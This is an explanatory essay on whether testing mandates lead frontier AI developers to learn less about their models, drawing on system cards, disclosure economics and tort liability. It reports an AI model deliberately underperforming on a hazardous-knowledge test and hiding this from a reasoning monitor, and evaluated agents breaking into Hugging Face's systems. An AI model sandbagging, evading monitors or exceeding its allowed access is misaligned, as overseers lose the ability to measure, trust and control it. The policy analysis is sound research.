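# Whether mandated pre-deployment testing leads AI developers to learn less about their own models

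## Pre-deployment testing and the ways a developer can avoid learning

Pre-deployment testing means checking a new model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it. Frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, do this testing. Laws usually identify these companies by their revenue and the amount of computing used in training. Developers mainly use dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help make a biological weapon or break into computer systems.

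Developers began pre-deployment testing voluntarily. They publish safety frameworks, which describe how a company assesses and manages severe risks from its models, and they report test results in system cards, the documents released with a model. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with a framework. Legislators are now turning parts of this practice into testing mandates, which are legal duties to evaluate a model, or have someone else evaluate it, before release. Critics worry that a developer under such a duty will arrange to learn less about its model, because a bad test result could lead to delay or a lawsuit.

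### One test from start to finish

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has enough detail to do that. Testers start from a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and how. In biology, at the risk level OpenAI calls High, the worry is that a novice could use the model to create a known biological threat. OpenAI hypothesizes that such a person mostly lacks laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and the tacit knowledge that practitioners rarely write down.

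The tasks follow from that hypothesis. One of the four High-level tests has 60 multiple-choice questions that OpenAI built with the firm Gryphon Scientific. OpenAI never published the questions, so that they could not have been in the model's training data. It compares the model's score with 80%, the score from taking the most common expert answer to each question.

Elicitation is the effort to draw out the most a model can do, through prompting, tools, extra training and time. It was difficult here because OpenAI trains its models to decline dangerous requests, and Astra declined many of them. Its raw score was 63.33%, well under the 80% bar. OpenAI then counted every refusal and evasive answer as a success, which raised the score to 90.00%. Out of 60 questions, Astra had answered 38 correctly and refused or evaded 16. It would have needed to get ten of those 16 right to reach 80%, and we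 can't tell from this test whether it could have.

Astra passed the bar on three of the four tests when refusals were counted as successes, but would have passed only two on raw scores. OpenAI decided to treat the model as High as a precaution and kept the safeguards for that level. It also said that two of the four tests may have become too easy to be informative, and that it might retire them.

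The cybersecurity test result disrupted OpenAI's work more. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, its top level, and that it was pausing any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. By September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, and it acknowledged delaying parts of the model's development and release over several weeks.

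### Where the developer has a choice

OpenAI could have chosen differently at nearly every step, starting with which risks to cover. Among the frameworks METR compared, Meta's covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, while Google DeepMind's also covered harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend). Some frameworks also let a developer skip the full set of tests. The version of Anthropic's framework that METR surveyed required no further testing for a model that was not "notably more capable" than the last one to get a comprehensive assessment.

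The developer also picks which version of the model to test, and this matters more than it may sound. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a position paper from the research group FAR.AI, argue that companies should test and report twice: once on a version without safeguards, which complies with every request it is able to fulfil, and once on the version with safeguards that customers will use. The unprotected version gives an estimate of the harm possible if someone gets round the safeguards, whether by a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat them), by retraining the model or by stealing it. The protected version shows whether the safeguards work at all. Their argument is that neither result supports a decision about release without the other:

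| | Model refuses dangerous requests | Model complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability found** | Probably safe to release, even as a free download | May be safe for now, but the safeguards need work before a stronger model arrives |
| **Dangerous capability found** | Possibly safe behind controlled access, with the model itself under guard | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

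*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a shorter FAR.AI paper making the same case, includes a small test of OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o. Both models scored 70 to 75% on a test of hazardous chemistry knowledge, but when the researchers rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. The knowledge test was a stand-in for testing versions without safeguards, which FAR.AI could not access. In an early 2025 review of company practice, FAR.AI found that Google had reported only on the protected version of Gemini 1.5, and Anthropic only on a "low-refusal" version of its Claude models, a term Anthropic did not define. OpenAI had reported on o1 both with and without safeguards.

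One practical difficulty with the proposal is that an unprotected version may not exist. Developers often train abilities and refusals together, so they have to build a separate version that doesn't refuse, and the extra training can make the model worse at the task being tested. OpenAI's o1 did better on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them.

Elicitation leaves a developer the most room to avoid learning what its model can do. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, cites research in which better elicitation improved performance about as much as using five to twenty times as much computing in training. Elicitation need not be expensive. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, opened two hacking competitions to anyone who wanted to enter an AI.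 For $7,500 in prizes, they got AI teams that finished in the top 5% of one competition and the top 10% of the other. They think some earlier evaluations "dramatically underestimated" models' hacking abilities.

Testers have to decide when to stop. METR (2024) advises them to sort the model's failures into "spurious" ones, which have an easy fix, and "real" ones, which have no obvious fix, before drawing conclusions. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets a higher standard for threats from sophisticated attackers, under which testers ideally continue until no known technique would predictably bring a large improvement. Both approaches are sensible, but they depend on the judgment of a tester who may have a launch date to meet. A tester in a hurry can record a failure caused by a broken tool as a limit of the model, and nobody would notice unless someone else repeated the work.

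Developers also choose when to test, and METR has argued that they usually do it too late. Its January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* points out that crash tests suit cars because cars endanger people once they are on the road, whereas a powerful model can do harm while it is still inside the company. Thieves may steal it, employees may misuse it, or it may act on goals nobody intended, and a test just before release comes too late to prevent any of these. METR considers pre-release testing probably necessary, but it also wants developers to test at least before widespread internal use, forecast what the next model will be able to do, and disclose more about unreleased models. An incident in 2026 supported the argument, when AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI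 models. In that case the testing itself caused the harm. A mandate that applies only at release would still let a developer avoid learning about its model in the months before.

### Why a low score is hard to interpret

Suppose a developer reports that its model produced nothing harmful in 520 attempts. The model may be safe. It may also be dangerous, and the testers may not have tried very hard. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much such a result is worth. Let q₁ be the chance that one attempt draws harmful behaviour out of a dangerous model, and q₀ the chance that it does so with an acceptable one. After n independent attempts with no harm, the odds that the model is dangerous should change by a factor of

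((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))ⁿ

Suppose an expert campaign would succeed against a dangerous model 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. A single failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by one ninth, so someone who began at 50% should now put the chance of danger at 10%. Now suppose a developer runs 520 routine prompts, and a dangerous model produces harm once in a thousand tries while an acceptable one does so once in two thousand. If none of the prompts produces harm, the odds are multiplied by 0.77, and 50% becomes about 44%. If the two rates are equal, the factor is 1, and the developer learns nothing about whether the model is dangerous, however many prompts it runs.

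Kaur still sees some value in such tests. For harms that turn up once in a hundred tries, 458 clean prompts are enough to shift the odds tenfold. The problem is rare and catastrophic behaviour, where nearly all the information comes from the testers' skill, which the score does not measure.

Capable testers can also form different impressions of the same model. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems but made no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's experts had seen Astra break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system. The targets differed, and the two companies may also have defined "hardened" differently, so both accounts may be accurate. But OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns hardened targets, so a company with only Irregular's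 result could have argued that its model was below the threshold.

A model may even score low deliberately. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had intentionally answered wrong. These results do not show that Astra underperforms without being told to.

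Readers outside the company are less able than the testers to interpret a test result. In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed a standard for reports on chemical and biological tests. It asks developers to record the exact version of the model, the safeguards active at the time, the elicitation methods and their limits, and what result would have changed the conclusion. Without those details, they argue, an outsider often cannot tell a weak model from weak elicitation. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) later compared published reports with the standard and found that detailed elicitation conditions were among the items developers reported least well.

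### Learning less and hiding

People who argue about testing mandates tend to conflate several kinds of conduct. Suppose a developer's staff suspect that a new model is unusually good at virology. The company could decline to test for this ability. It could test shallowly, for example by giving multiple-choice questions to a version of the model that refuses half of them, and accept the low score. It could test properly but make sure that nobody writes down the result. Or it could file a full internal report and leave the finding out of the system card.

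A company that skips a test or runs a shallow one learns less than it could have, while one that deliberately leaves a finding unrecorded or unpublished has learned it and is hiding it. Unrecorded findings are also partly lost to the company itself, because the people who ran the test move on and whoever tests the next model starts from nothing. Any of these practices can produce a system card with nothing alarming in it, so a thin card is poor evidence that the developer did not look, and it does not prove bad faith either. McCaslin and colleagues note that testers work under severe time pressure and that some details would help an attacker, and they recommend giving sensitive material to an independent body that can vouch for it.

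The distinction matters for policy because a duty to publish results does nothing about a test that nobody ran. It also matters for a developer's motives. Under negligence law, a party is liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it is liable however careful it was. A worrying test result could help a plaintiff prove negligence by showing that a developer knew of a danger and did too little. Litigation discovery, which lets each side in a lawsuit demand the other's internal documents, can bring that result into court even if the company never published it. That gives a developer a reason to avoid writing findings down, and perhaps a reason to avoid having them at all, though courts can apply the doctrine of willful blindness to people who deliberately avoid confirming what they suspect.

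Several jurisdictions now require developers to assess and report risks. The EU does this through its AI Act, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on safety frameworks and incident reporting. Requirements for testing by outsiders are still mostly proposals. The Massachusetts Senate has passed a requirement for independent evaluators, but *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the House version of the bill lacks it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give the federal government that power, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act* would require independent testing before use.

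People still disagree about whether a testing mandate leaves developers knowing more or less about their own models than they would without one. Some critics argue that they learn less, because the mandate makes findings damaging to the developer, who also controls how thoroughly to test. One reply is that liability had already made findings damaging before any mandate existed, and that a duty to test regardless of what the company already knows removes the option of staying ignorant. Another is that both sides overestimate the law's effect, because a company has to know what its models can do in order to build, sell and protect them.

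## The argument that testing mandates reward ignorance

When regulators require a test, they have to specify which test. US rules require bicycle manufacturers to check that the brakes work for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for anyone heavier, and don't require them to find out how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must check that a mattress withstands a flame of a set intensity for 30 minutes, but they don't have to test it for longer or find out whether the smoke is toxic. Polinsky and Shavell give both examples in a footnote to *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010). They think regulators usually know too little to control how much a company learns about its own products.

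Critics argue that testing mandates give AI developers a reason to learn less about their models. A mandate sets a minimum test and attaches duties to a bad result, such as reporting it, postponing the release or adding safeguards. The regulator sees only the tests that the developer ran and can't know what further testing would have found. Each test beyond the minimum could therefore bring expensive obligations, which gives a company that tested deeply before the mandate a reason to stop once it passes the minimum.

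OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra illustrate how much can depend on further testing. A rule based only on the raw score on the 60-question biology test would have cleared the model, and a less thorough company could have avoided the delay that followed the cybersecurity finding. OpenAI investigated anyway, so a developer can resist the incentive to learn less.

Economists have studied versions of this problem since the 1980s, usually by modeling a seller who may or may not know about a product's flaws. They start from a result that seems to make hiding those flaws pointless.

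### Unraveling

Suppose products are worth anything from $0 to $100 to a buyer, with every value equally likely, and each seller knows what its own product is worth and can prove it. If all the sellers kept quiet, buyers would pay the average, $50. But then every seller with a product worth more than $50 would prove it. Buyers would then pay only $25, the average value of the remaining products, so sellers with products worth between $25 and $50 would prove their value too. This would continue until only the seller with the worst product had nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this unraveling, and *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) is one of the original accounts of it. If it worked everywhere, nobody would need a disclosure law, because buyers would assume that any seller who kept quiet had the worst product.

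It only works if buyers are sure that the seller knows. Suppose instead that half of the sellers have never tested their products, and that buyers can't tell which half. A silent seller may be hiding something or may have nothing to hide. Let p be the price that buyers pay a silent seller. Sellers who tested and found a value above p will prove it, and those who found less will keep quiet. The quiet ones make up p/200 of all sellers, and their products are worth p/2 on average. The price settles where buyers are right about the silent group as a whole:

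p = (½ × 50 + p/200 × p/2) ÷ (½ + p/200)

The solution is about $41. A seller who knows that its product is worth $10 can stay silent and collect $41, because buyers can't distinguish it from sellers who never tested. Polinsky and Shavell say that such sellers "ride on the coattails" of those who didn't test.

Unraveling also requires an audience that cares about the flaw. In these economic models, the buyer is the person who gets hurt, and so pays less for a risky product. But someone who subscribes to an AI model for programming help loses little if it could also help a stranger make a pathogen, and may not pay any less for it. Customers will do little to punish a developer for silence about that kind of risk, so the pressure to disclose has to come from regulators, courts or public opinion. This is one reason legislators want disclosure laws.

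### What compulsory disclosure does to testing

Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that a law forcing sellers to reveal their test results can backfire, though it might look like a simple fix for incomplete unraveling. In their model, the seller does not yet know the quality of its product but can find out privately, at no cost.

With no disclosure law, this seller gains nothing by staying ignorant. Buyers assume that anyone who could test for free has done so, and they take silence as a sign of a bad result, so the seller may as well test and, by unraveling, disclose. Suppose instead that a law requires sellers to reveal any result they have. A law-abiding seller then stays silent only if it never tested, so buyers believe that a silent seller doesn't know the quality of its product, and they pay the average price for an untested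 one, $50 in the example above. Staying ignorant can therefore be profitable under the law.

Whether a seller chooses to test further depends on how the gain from a good result compares with the loss from a bad one. A frontier developer that is free to release its model after the minimum test has little to gain from another clean result, and a bad one could delay it by months, so it is a seller that would choose not to test further.

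Polinsky and Shavell dropped the assumption that testing is free. In their model each firm faces its own cost of finding out h, the harm that its product can be expected to cause. Consumers know how likely each level of harm is in general, but not whether a given firm has investigated. Let π(h) be the firm's profit when consumers believe that the harm is h. If the law compels disclosure, a test is worth this much to the firm:

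E[π(h)] − π(E[h])

The first term is the firm's average profit once everyone knows the result, and the second is its profit when everyone assumes average harm. The difference is positive because a firm that knows how risky its product is can price it better.

If disclosure is voluntary, let hₛ be the harm that consumers expect from a silent firm. The firm reveals its result only when h is below hₛ, and the test is worth

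∫ [π(h) − π(hₛ)] f(h) dh, taken from h = 0 to h = hₛ

where f(h) is the probability density of h. Results worse than hₛ have dropped out of the sum, because the firm can keep them to itself.

Polinsky and Shavell proved that a test is always worth more to a firm when disclosure is voluntary than when it is compulsory. Voluntary disclosure helps a firm that tests, because it can hide a bad result, and hurts a firm that doesn't, because consumers suspect it of hiding one. In the example of products worth $0 to $100, a seller under voluntary disclosure can expect an average of about $59 if it tests and about $41 if it doesn't, so it would pay up to about $17 for the test. Under compulsory disclosure it can expect $50 either way, so it would pay nothing.

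Firms that disclose voluntarily also conceal their worst results, so more testing does not always lead to a better outcome. Polinsky and Shavell found that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can leave society better off, and they could not find a simple condition that determines which. In their model, voluntary disclosure is better when the extra good news that reaches consumers is worth more than the bad news that firms hide. That condition doesn't fit AI well, because legislators are mainly interested in the bad news.

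Another feature of the model also makes it fit AI less well, but this one helps the critics. In the model, the firm decides how carefully to make its product before it learns how harmful the product is, so a test can tell consumers whether to buy but can't lead to a safer product. Frontier developers, however, test largely so that they can add safeguards. A developer that hides a danger it has found can still act on what it knows, which it couldn't do if it had never run the test. A law that replaced secret findings with no findings would therefore leave the public worse off.

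Some of the research counts against the critics. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that sellers who may keep quiet have too strong an incentive to acquire information, and that compulsory disclosure is socially desirable for them. Some of the testing that a disclosure law discourages may not be worth doing, if its only purpose is to get a better price. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* later qualified the case for compulsion. It accepts that compulsory disclosure gives the ideal result when sellers and buyers start out equally informed, but finds that this no longer holds when sellers know more than buyers before they investigate, and that voluntary disclosure then works better under some conditions. AI developers do know more than outsiders before any formal test, because they have watched the model train and worked with its predecessors.

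All of this assumes that the state can find out whether a company has a test result to disclose. Polinsky and Shavell defend the assumption by pointing to subpoenas and testimony under oath. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* instead assumes that an investigator only sometimes detects that a seller withheld information, in which case the seller pays damages. Even an investigator who always detected withholding couldn't find the result of a test that the company never ran.

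### Choosing an easy test

So far the seller has had only one test to take or refuse, but a developer has many and can choose how hard each one is. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, modelled a seller who picks a test privately, sees the result and then decides whether to publish it. Any test may fail to produce a usable result, so a seller with a bad result can always claim to have none. Buyers learn which test the seller took only if the seller publishes the result.

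DeMarzo and colleagues found that the seller picks the test under which buyers would pay the least if no result were published. Suppose buyers expect test A and would pay $40 to a seller who published nothing. The seller could secretly take test B instead. If buyers knew about the switch, they would pay only $35 when nothing was published. But they think the seller took A, so the seller can publish B's result if it is good and otherwise publish nothing and still collect $40. Sellers stop being tempted to switch only when buyers already expect the test that leads them to pay the least when nothing is published.

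This pushes sellers towards simple pass/fail tests that are too easy. Buyers would learn more if the bar were higher and products that now barely pass were grouped with those that fail. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that a regulator can improve the information in the market by setting minimum standards.

In the model, sellers left alone choose weak tests, and a well-chosen minimum standard makes them choose stronger ones, which weakens the case against testing mandates. But sellers who fail in the model lose only the benefit of a pass, while a developer that fails a mandated test could also have to delay or rebuild its AI system. DeMarzo and colleagues report that sellers choose easier tests when bad news hurts them more than good news helps. However, sellers who privately expect to do well choose harder tests to set themselves apart. Developers who are confident in a system's safety might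 do the same, which would leave the problem concentrated among developers with doubts.

Official testing can also displace testing by other people. Companies sometimes test a competitor's products in the hope of getting them taken off the market, and Plambeck and Taylor (2015), in *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards*, showed that they do less of this when a regulator tests too. As a result, firms can end up making less effort to comply. Rival labs and independent researchers already examine one another's models, and they might do less of it if they believed that a government agency was testing the models adequately. Whether the agency's testing made up for the loss would depend on how good the agency was at it.

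### Liability and the decision to investigate

A developer that finds a danger also has to think about lawsuits. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, analysed when the threat of being sued leads someone to find out how dangerous an activity is. The answer turned out to depend on what the court asks. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, summarise his results, which come to this:

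| What the court asks | Incentive to investigate |
|---|---|
| Did the activity cause the harm? (strict liability) | About right |
| Did the defendant investigate as it should have, and then take proper care? | About right |
| Did it take the care that someone with a sensible amount of knowledge would have taken? | About right |
| Did it take proper care, given what it actually knew? | Too weak |
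| Did it take the care that the true risk called for, even if finding out was not worth the cost? | Too strong |

Critics of mandates have the fourth row in mind. Suppose a court expects a developer to spend $10 million on precautions if it doesn't know whether its model is dangerous, nothing if it knows the model is safe, and $150 million if it knows the model is dangerous. If one model in ten is dangerous, finding out raises average spending on precautions from $10 million to $15 million. A developer that always meets the standard never pays for harm, so knowledge costs it $5 million even when the test is free. According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle, information has a negative value to the company under this rule whenever the appropriate level of care rises more than in proportion to the damage at stake.

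Bajtelsmit and Thistle also added insurance, which Shavell had left out. An insured company that doesn't know how dangerous its product is can pay a premium based on the average risk. If it investigates, its premium will depend on what it finds, which the literature calls classification risk. A risk-averse company may then prefer not to know, even if finding out is free and would lead to better decisions. Insurers can partly fix this. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that under strict liability, insurers can write policies that also cover the risk of learning bad news, which restores the company's incentive to investigate.

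The decision-makers have less at stake than the company does. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research that found only thirteen cases in twenty-five years in which outside directors (board members who are not company employees) had to pay anything from their own pockets.

Even under strict liability, a company rarely expects to pay for all the harm it might cause, because victims may not sue and the company may not have the money. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell treated this as the basic weakness of liability and regulators' ignorance of the risks as the basic weakness of regulation. He recommended using liability and regulation together. The critics worry that both weaknesses apply to deep testing, because the regulator does not know enough to require the right test and the courts do not make companies pay enough for skipping it.

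### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a deep test costs a developer $2 million and has a 10% chance of revealing a danger that would cost $100 million to fix, including the cost of the delay. The expected cost of testing is therefore $12 million, which is $2 million for the test plus 10% of $100 million for the fix.

A dangerous model that nobody fixes has a 5% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, so its expected harm is $500 million. Only one model in ten is dangerous, so the expected harm from an untested model is $50 million. Society should want the test, which costs $12 million and avoids that expected harm.

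The developer, however, compares the $12 million with what it expects to pay itself. Call a the share of the harm that falls on a developer that didn't know about the danger. It will run the test only if

50a > 12, which means a > 0.24

| Share of the harm the developer pays (a) | Expected cost of testing | Expected cost of not testing | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12m | $50m | Tests |
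| 0.5 | $12m | $25m | Tests |
| 0.24 | $12m | $12m | Indifferent |
| 0.1 | $12m | $5m | Doesn't test |

At a share of 0.1, a developer saves $7 million by staying ignorant. To remove that incentive, a regulator would have to make the developer expect at least $7 million in fines for shallow testing. Recent state laws allow a maximum fine of about $1 million for a first violation. Even if the regulator caught every shallow test, a $1 million fine would raise the cost of ignorance to only $6 million, half the cost of looking. If the regulator caught one shallow test in ten, the fine would have to be $70 million.

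This calculation doesn't show that a mandate makes things worse. To show that, the critics need a developer that would test without a mandate but stop testing under one. The developer with a share of 0.1 would not have tested without a mandate either. If it had discovered the danger, it would have expected to pay $50 million in damages for leaving it alone, and would not have spent $100 million on the fix. The calculation does show that weak liability produces ignorance and that small fines don't correct it, but supporters of mandates start from the same premise.

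Such a case is easy to construct. Suppose the share is 0.2 and the developer could also buy a $20 million safeguard that halves the risk from a danger. Without a mandate, a developer that finds the danger spends $20 million on the safeguard and expects to pay $50 million in damages for the remaining risk, or $70 million in total. It has a 10% chance of finding the danger, so its expected cost of testing is $9 million, including $2 million for the test. Its expected cost without testing is $10 million, so it tests.

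Suppose a law now requires any developer that finds such a danger to carry out the full $100 million fix. Testing for the danger again costs $12 million and not testing still costs $10 million, so the developer stops testing for it. The mandate raises the expected harm from $25 million to $50 million, even though the developer complies with the law by running the minimum test, which would not find the danger. An expected fine of more than $2 million would reverse the decision, but the $1 million maximum is again too low.

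The mandate backfires here because it removes the developer's less expensive response to bad news without making it more expensive to stay ignorant. If the law had forced the developer to run the deep test, the expected harm would have fallen to zero.

### Saying less

One AI-specific version of the argument concerns companies' public statements. California's SB 53, a 2025 law for frontier developers, penalises materially false statements about catastrophic risk. In an online discussion of the bill that year, a critic objected that the safest way to comply would be to say nothing, at least in interviews and blog posts. The critic thought the bill would discourage a company's staff most when they wanted to contradict prevailing opinion, and compared this with the early discussion of COVID-19.

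A defender of the provision replied that it would be a problem on its own, but that the bill also required companies to publish summaries of their frameworks for catastrophic risk and of their assessments of specific models, so they could not avoid the subject altogether. The critic, who had not meant to judge the bill as a whole, answered that those duties might outweigh the incentive to say less but did not remove it, and did not cover podcasts and blog posts. The defender accepted that the incentive existed, but thought the penalty for bad-faith falsehoods was still worth having as long as the required publications were detailed enough. Their level of detail would depend on how the state implemented the law.

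Formal models differ on whether such penalties make companies say less. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, studied firms that investors can sue for failing to disclose bad news, and found that the threat of lawsuits makes them disclose less good news. They also found that stricter law can be an efficient way to get information to investors. *Regulating Product Communication* examines fines for false claims about product quality and finds that competing firms may instead disclose too much. In that model a low fine is always worse than no fine, which is a bad sign for laws with small maximum penalties.

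The exchange about SB 53 concerned companies that withhold what they know. A penalty for false statements can also reward ignorance if it covers only statements made in bad faith. "We have found no evidence that this model can help build a biological weapon" is true whether the developer searched for months or never searched. A developer that has not looked can honestly give this reassurance, while one that has seen a worrying result has to choose its words carefully or keep quiet. Readers can tell these developers apart only if the law also requires companies to describe how they looked, so the defender's condition about detail matters here too.

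### What the argument assumes

The argument fails if the regulator can see how deeply a developer tested. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that in their own model, requiring firms to disclose their findings would do no damage if the government could perfectly regulate how much they investigate. Nobody can regulate AI testing perfectly, but a regulator can ask how many hours the testers spent, which version of the model they used and what they tried, and can have someone else repeat the work. In the worked example, a regulator who caught half of all shallow tests could get the reluctant developer to test deeply with a fine of just over $14 million. The critics' argument holds only if detection and fines together stay too low to make developers test deeply. The precedent they have most reason to cite is US law on toxic chemicals, which long required manufacturers to report the hazards they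 knew of but seldom to test for them.

The argument also requires that ignorance lower what the developer expects to pay. If courts held an ignorant developer responsible for all the harm, it would expect to pay $50 million by skipping a $12 million test, so it would run the test. But courts can't make a company pay more than it has. A company that could pay only $1 billion towards $10 billion of harm has a share of at most 0.1, whatever it knew. It would skip the test in the example only because it can't pay, so neither better rules about knowledge nor a weaker mandate would change its decision.

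Finally, the argument assumes that findings are expensive, and legislators control this assumption most directly. A law can require a full rebuild after a bad result, or it can accept any safeguard that reduces the risk enough. It can also be more lenient about a finding reported promptly than about one that comes out later. If the fix in the example cost $10 million instead of $100 million, testing would cost $3 million in expectation, and even a developer that expected to pay only a tenth of the harm would run the test.

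## The argument that liability is the cause and mandates are the cure

Under tort law, which lets people sue over injuries other than broken contracts, people harmed by an AI model can sue its developer whether or not any law required the developer to test it. If a developer's findings about its model already increase what it pays in those lawsuits, developers had a reason to avoid findings before any legislature mandated testing, and requiring them to test might be the remedy. Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, makes a detailed case for this view in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

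In a 2024 Wall Street Journal op-ed, Ramakrishnan wanted to regulate AI by building on tort law, and thought prescriptive rules might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't yet emerged. He now thinks they are emerging, and that relying on liability alone is "in certain respects perverse".

### How lawsuits make findings expensive

Suppose someone uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer for negligence. The hospital has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. A developer that tested thoroughly can offer its tests as evidence of care. But the hospital may be able to use the same test records to show that the model was capable of the attack and that the developer knew of the danger. Evidence that the developer knew could expose it to punitive damages, which courts add to compensation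 only when the conduct was malicious or reckless.

Fear of bad publicity already discourages companies from investigating their products, and Ramakrishnan claims that lawsuits discourage them further. He expects the problem to be worse for AI than for cars or chemicals, whose manufacturers also answer to regulators. The problem also matters more for AI because a few companies hold so much of the expertise that everyone else depends on them to find out how dangerous their models are.

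His evidence comes mainly from lawsuits over toxic substances, not from AI companies' decisions about testing. The early lawsuits over chatbots provide mixed evidence. In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. Their complaint uses thin testing as evidence against the company, alleging that it squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to release GPT-4o a day before a Google launch. OpenAI answered in its defence that it had tested the model thoroughly, including on users' mental health, and that the model had passed.

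*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) generalises from the second half of that exchange. Drawing on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity, it argues that thorough documentation lowers a responsible developer's exposure to lawsuits. This is plausible for a developer whose tests found no problems, or who fixed the ones they found. But a developer has to decide whether to test before it knows which kind of record it will have.

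### Strict liability as the alternative

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would rather change the liability rule than rely on regulators. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), he proposes strict liability, under which developers are liable for the harm they cause even if they were careful. He thinks that government agencies know too little to write good safety rules, and that developers will work out what is safe if they have to pay for that harm. He expects them to test before release, among other precautions.

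Shavell's finding that strict liability gives about the right incentive to investigate supports him. If a developer must pay for harm regardless of what it knew, learning about a danger can't increase what it owes, and only helps it decide which precautions are worth buying.

Weil would address catastrophes too large for any company to pay for by awarding punitive damages in near misses. He imagines an AI system that deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial, where each suffers $100,000 of harm. A jury concludes that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would divide that sum among the plaintiffs, giving each $20 million on top of the $100,000. The punitive award would depend on the size of the risk, and plaintiffs would not have to prove malice or recklessness. He would also make developers buy liability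 insurance before deploying potentially dangerous systems, and insurers would presumably want evidence of safety before selling it.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil acknowledges that this use of punitive damages works only if near misses are common. If there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum, but if there were only ten, they probably couldn't cover enough.

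Legislators could adopt the simpler half of the proposal soon. A model bill that the Future of Life Institute (2026) published in July would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm and bar the defence that a model acted unexpectedly. Victims would still have to show that the model caused the harm.

Ramakrishnan thinks this remaining requirement could worsen the incentive to stay ignorant. A plaintiff suing for negligence must prove a lack of care as well as causation. Under strict liability, causation is nearly the whole case, so evidence that a model can do harm damages its developer more. His example is a developer deciding whether to release a model as a free download, despite the greater risk of misuse. If the developer ran the model on its own servers, it could log how people used it, and victims of a cyberattack could use those logs to trace the attack. Tracing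 an attack to a downloaded copy would be much harder. That gives the developer a reason to choose the riskier release under either rule, but under negligence law it also has to worry that a jury will call the choice careless.

He adds that evidence of fault would still matter under strict liability, because proof that a company knew of a danger could bring punitive damages and lead a jury to award more for pain and suffering.

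They also disagree about harms that would bankrupt the developer. Ramakrishnan describes a company worth $5 billion whose model could do $200 billion of damage. Basic precautions costing $10 million leave a 1% chance of disaster, better ones costing $50 million leave 0.5%, and the best, at $200 million, leave 0.1%. The company can't lose more than its $5 billion. Under strict liability, moving from the basic precautions to the better ones costs it an extra $40 million and reduces its expected loss by only $25 million, so it keeps the basic ones. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law gives it more reason to be careful, because careful companies may escape liability altogether.

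On his figures, that argument justifies the $50 million precautions but not the $200 million ones. Basic precautions cost the company $60 million, including its expected loss. If the better precautions were certain to clear it in court, it would save $10 million by spending $50 million on them. But it would never spend $200 million to avoid a $60 million cost, even though moving from the better precautions to the best would prevent $800 million of expected harm for an extra $150 million. Such a company could know exactly how dangerous its model was and still decline to pay for the best safeguards, so Ramakrishnan wants the law to require developers to reduce risks as well as investigate them.

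### What a finding adds to a plaintiff's case

Much of the disagreement about testing is over whether the evidence it produces affects how much victims recover. In a model like Shavell's, victims recover the same amount whether or not the developer tested. Ramakrishnan expects them to recover more if the developer's own files contain proof of the danger.

With no mandate, the developer in the earlier example that expected to pay a fifth of any harm would have two options if its test revealed a danger. It could buy a $20 million safeguard that left $250 million of expected harm, or a $100 million fix that left none.

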